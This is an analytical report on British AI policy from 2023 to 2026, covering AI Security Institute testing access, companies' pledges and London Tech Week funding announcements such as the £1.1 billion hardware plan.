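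At the July hearing, Narayan had defended the voluntary system on its results. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained pre-deployment access through legislation, whereas Britain had obtained it by building a team the companies found useful. He did not rule out a law, but thought anyone proposing one should show it would work better. His argument was strong in July but became weaker in September, when AISI lost access despite being just as capable as before.

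On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham, who read out two passages to a committee of MPs the next day. Downing Street published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) that afternoon. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors said that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

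Both 2023 promises dealt with models that companies were going to release, but if a company uses a powerful model internally for months to develop its successor, some of the danger may arise before any pre-release test begins. The committee had listed weak controls on internal use as a separate gap. Burnham responded to the letter with four principles, one of which was independent verification of how developers manage risks, possibly by experts "embedded within the AI labs". That would be deeper access than anything Sunak described, but Burnham offered it as the start of an international conversation and did not propose a British law.

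Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. His position is consistent with Burnham's principles if the government wants rules that many countries adopt together, though it would have to wait for those rules.

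Reynolds has a point about Britain's bargaining power. The committee itself acknowledged that most developers of the leading models are outside British jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but a company would lose far more by leaving the European market than the British one. A British law might not even have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations and the duty to submit a model might have applied only to models offered in Britain.

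However, his warning is mainly about whether British customers could buy the models, not whether AISI could test them. Relying on goodwill is also risky, because Britain has already lost testing access even though it passed no law. Britain also has more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Compulsion could also damage AISI's relationships with the companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body, but still supports a narrow law on frontier AI safety. A separate regulator could hold the legal powers while AISI ran the tests. A limited duty to submit models before offering them in Britain still seems worth having, although it would not protect AISI against another request from Washington.

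### How each company has done

Google DeepMind has probably kept the June 2023 pledge. It seems to have been the first of the three to give AISI something close to pre-release access, and it gave similar access again for Gemini 3. It fell short of the Bletchley agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro if, as reported, AISI received the model only after release. The reports of the White House request in September 2026 named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The public does not know how deep AISI's access to Google's models goes, or whether AISI has seen all the major ones.

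OpenAI was slower to start, but the public evidence of deep access is strongest for OpenAI because of the work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It kept the pledge for those models and, with some limits on the testing, for GPT-5.5. It is unknown whether OpenAI kept the pledge for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic also gave pre-release access to several models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it has the clearest documented failure. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after release, apparently because the White House asked it to, so it did not give early access in any ordinary sense. The press described this as a request, not a legal order, so Anthropic could in principle have refused, though refusing so soon after the June directive would have carried some risk. No public record shows whether AISI later received Mythos 5.1 before other foreign users, which is the only way Anthropic could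 still claim to have given AISI priority.

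## What have governments announced about AI at London Tech Week since 2023?

Since Sunak's speech, politicians have used London Tech Week mainly to promise computing power, skills and investment. The totals they quote sometimes mix public money with companies' spending plans, and some of the boldest promises are targets without funding.

### 2024: a festival during an election campaign

The 2024 festival opened on 10 June, less than four weeks before a general election. TechInformed's *London Tech Week 2024 Wayve NatWest and WPP seize the AI opportunity* (2024) reported that the campaign made major policy announcements unlikely on the first day. Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor of London, opened the event and joked that the organisers had considered showing off an AI-generated robot, but that Rishi Sunak was unavailable.

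The government offered no new money, and the main news about AI came from the opposition. On 12 June Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, promised to put AISI on a "statutory footing". He also said Labour would require frontier AI companies to release their safety data (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). Kyle wanted to keep the voluntary code that the companies already followed and back it with a law, so that new companies would have to meet the same standards.

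Kyle's other promises were about growth. He would keep the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created the year before, and set up a National Data Library, though he did not say what it would cost. He also wanted to make it easier to build data centres, including on the green belt, according to Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy*. The Conservatives promised over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters. Davies pointed out that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had already announced that money the previous autumn.

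Labour and the Conservatives were closer on AI regulation than Kyle suggested in his speech. At the 2023 festival Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had promised "an overarching regulatory framework" for AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to regulate only the leading developers. Lee, Fett and Arshad (2024), in *Key insights from the London Tech Week 2024*, noted that this resembled the Conservative government's position in February, when it said it was considering binding requirements for such developers. The main difference was that Labour had promised to introduce regulation.

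### 2025: compute, skills and a planning tool

Starmer opened the festival as prime minister on 9 June 2025. The largest sum of public money in his speech, *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025* (Starmer, 2025), was an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's compute twentyfold. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said the next day that the government aimed to reach that level by the end of the decade.

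Starmer also announced TechFirst, a programme to train up to a million young people in technology. The published text of his remarks puts its cost at £185 million, while *London Tech Week Day 1 AI takes centre stage*, by the public relations agency Liberty Communications, gives £187 million. Starmer may have misspoken. A separate promise to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030 was a target the government had set with 11 large companies.

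The planning tool, Extract, turns old handwritten planning documents into digital records. Starmer said it could process 100 records a day, compared with the usual five, and that councils in Exeter, Westminster, and Nuneaton and Bedworth were trying it. He was proud that the government had built it "in-house", though Liberty Communications reported that it ran on Google's Gemini model. Both can be true if civil servants built the tool around Google's model.

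Starmer said in the speech that Liquidity, a finance company, would base its European headquarters in London, which he described as a £1.5 billion investment. He also said that Nvidia, the American chip company, would expand its laboratory in Bristol and help train people in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was there for an "in conversation" session, and Starmer thanked him from the stage.

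The following day, *Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week 2025* (Kyle, 2025) announced a Centre for AI-Driven Innovation in London, in partnership with Imperial College and the World Economic Forum, to speed up AI adoption. Kyle also launched OpenBind, a database of how drugs interact with the proteins they target, and new fellowships for AI researchers. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle recycles old announcements at London Tech Week* called OpenBind the only new detail in the speech. That seems a little harsh, since Kyle presented the centre and the fellowships as new too, but much of the rest listed things the government had already done.

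### 2026: the "third path"

On 8 June 2026 Starmer told the festival that Britain could ignore AI, remove all the guardrails, or take a "third path" of backing British companies while making sure the rest of the country shared the rewards. The main new funding was £400 million for specialist AI chips, part of a plan for "sovereign" compute, meaning compute that Britain controls.

Starmer's firmest demand was that technology companies introduce controls on devices to stop children from sending or receiving sexually explicit images. He said he would change the law if they refused. As evidence that he meant it, he cited the government's action earlier that year over Grok, the AI system that people had used to create explicit images.

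That day, at a separate summit in the Science Museum, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, set out a package to help businesses and workers adopt AI. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026) said her message there and throughout the festival was winning "for Britain on AI". She said the government's initial investment in the package was over £200 million and aimed to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. In *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, Stan (2026) added this to the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan that Kendall also launched that day. Stan also listed AI assistants for judges and a Homelessness Data Lab, for which the government gave no budget.

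Companies pledged more than the government did. The American chip maker AMD promised up to £2 billion over five years, partly for high-performance computing with Cambridge and Imperial and partly to buy stakes in British start-ups. Nebius, a cloud computing provider, pledged about £1.7 billion for three new installations of Nvidia hardware (Dina, 2026, *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW*). Both companies hope to profit from these investments, so the pledges should not be added to the government's figures.

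### What is in the £1.1 billion?

Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, described the hardware plan in detail on 9 June. Four items account for the total:

| Item | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new chips | £120 million | At least £20 million for a laboratory that tests them |
| Skills | £80 million | Bursaries, doctoral training and work in schools |
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | The £400 million for specialist chips |
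| British Business Bank investment | Up to £150 million | A stake in a private fund for hardware companies |
| **Total** | **£1.1 billion** | |

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) places the £400 million that Starmer announced "within this £750m" programme, so adding it separately would wrongly raise the total to £1.5 billion. The mistake was easy to make because Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) first described the plan as building on Starmer's £400 million, although its list of details put the chips inside the supercomputer's budget.

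The British Business Bank has a £150 million stake in a fund led by Playground Global, an American investor. A separate £150 million, part of the £400 million, is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product before it is fully developed, provided it meets agreed standards. A start-up can then show investors that it has a customer. The government set aside the remaining £250 million to buy more chips once it knew which designs worked.

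About £135 million of the £1.1 billion repeated earlier promises. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists only £45 million of the skills money as new, and the government had already announced £100 million of the advance commitment. The overlap could be larger, because it is unclear how much of the supercomputer's budget comes from the £1 billion that Starmer announced for public compute in 2025. The bank's investment was still subject to legal and financial checks.

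The case for sovereign compute seemed to grow stronger within days, when Washington issued its order against foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called the loss of a frontier model to a decision made abroad "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The university has an interest in that case, since one of the national supercomputers is in Bristol. The loss also only partly supports the hardware plan, because British companies had lost a model, and more chips would help only if Britain had a comparable model to run on them.

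### Did growth replace safety?

In his 2023 speech, Sunak covered the testing of frontier models (through the access pledge), the most severe risks (through the planned summit) and the government body responsible for both (the Taskforce). Starmer mentioned none of these subjects in his 2025 or 2026 speeches. The published text of the 2026 speech leaves out some party political passages, but these are unlikely to have been about AISI.

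When Starmer talked about safety in 2026, he meant protecting children online. In 2025 he had treated public fear of AI mostly as an obstacle, calling it a far greater challenge to adoption than regulation. Kyle went further that year, warning that countries "preoccupied with avoiding risk" could end up resisting innovation. Kyle was talking about reform in general, and his example was a government chatbot that had started speaking French. But when he listed promises from his 2024 festival speech that he said Labour had kept, he left out the two on AI safety.

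Kendall's 2026 speech was more balanced. She acknowledged risks to national security, jobs and democracy. She named AISI once, when she listed British strengths to attract investors, alongside the universities and a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach to regulation.

The best defence of Starmer and his ministers is that safety no longer needed a speech at London Tech Week. The team Sunak described in 2023 had barely begun work, but by 2025 AISI was an established institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. Ministers also discussed safety elsewhere, such as in Narayan's speech on AI security at Imperial in October 2026. Even the spending on compute may help safety a little, since AISI is among the bodies expected to use the new chips.

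This defence works for research but not for legislation, because AISI cannot give itself legal powers. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle was still promising later in 2024 to introduce a bill in that session of Parliament that would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. No such bill followed. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the next session, included bills on cybersecurity, health data and facial recognition but none on AI (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

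The missing bill is much stronger evidence than the speeches that safety had lost priority, because it shows that Labour had let the main AI safety promise it made at the festival lapse before Starmer left office. The speeches alone are weak evidence, because politicians tell founders and investors what they want to hear.

### After Starmer

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, two weeks after his speech. Kyle had promised at the festival to keep the science and technology department, but Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished it. Downing Street confirmed the decision on 20 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

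Burnham divided the department's work among three others. AISI and overall AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department took AI investment, infrastructure and semiconductors, while the culture department took digital skills and cybersecurity. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Taskforce, to direct the government's AI strategy. The former science minister Patrick Vallance chairs it.

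The government argued that technology matters to every part of the economy and should not be confined to one department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought Burnham risked spreading AI policy so thinly that nobody would be in charge of it. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done until September or October. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change "a mistake" because it would make coordination harder. AISI may have gained, since it is now closer to the prime minister, but the compute and skills programmes that Starmer announced together now belong to different departments.

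The government still went ahead with the hardware plan. It had promised to award the £150 million advance commitment "this summer", but did not announce the contracts until 6 December. The contracts, worth £146.8 million, went to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

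Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) reported progress on the whole plan. The word "delivered" overstates that progress, because the government's list includes the chip contracts, which it had signed only that week, and a £48 million skills budget that covers several years. Still, some of the work has clearly begun. The government has awarded bursaries to 700 undergraduates, and the testing laboratory is running real workloads on British hardware. The supercomputer is not due until 2030, and it is unclear whether the British Business Bank has completed its investment in the Playground fund.

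There has also been progress on the 2025 promises. Starmer said in June 2026 that 1.7 million workers had received AI training, which is slightly ahead of the pace needed to reach 7.5 million by 2030, but he did not say how much training each had. Zenith, a new supercomputer in Cambridge, has added to public compute, but the promised twentyfold increase is still years away. Starmer also said AI was speeding up planning decisions, but gave no figures for Extract.

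The results of the other promises are harder to judge. There is no clear evidence that device makers have met Starmer's demand on explicit images, or that Burnham's government intends to carry out Starmer's threat to legislate. AMD has until 2031 to invest, and because it pledged "up to" £2 billion, it could spend much less and still keep its promise.
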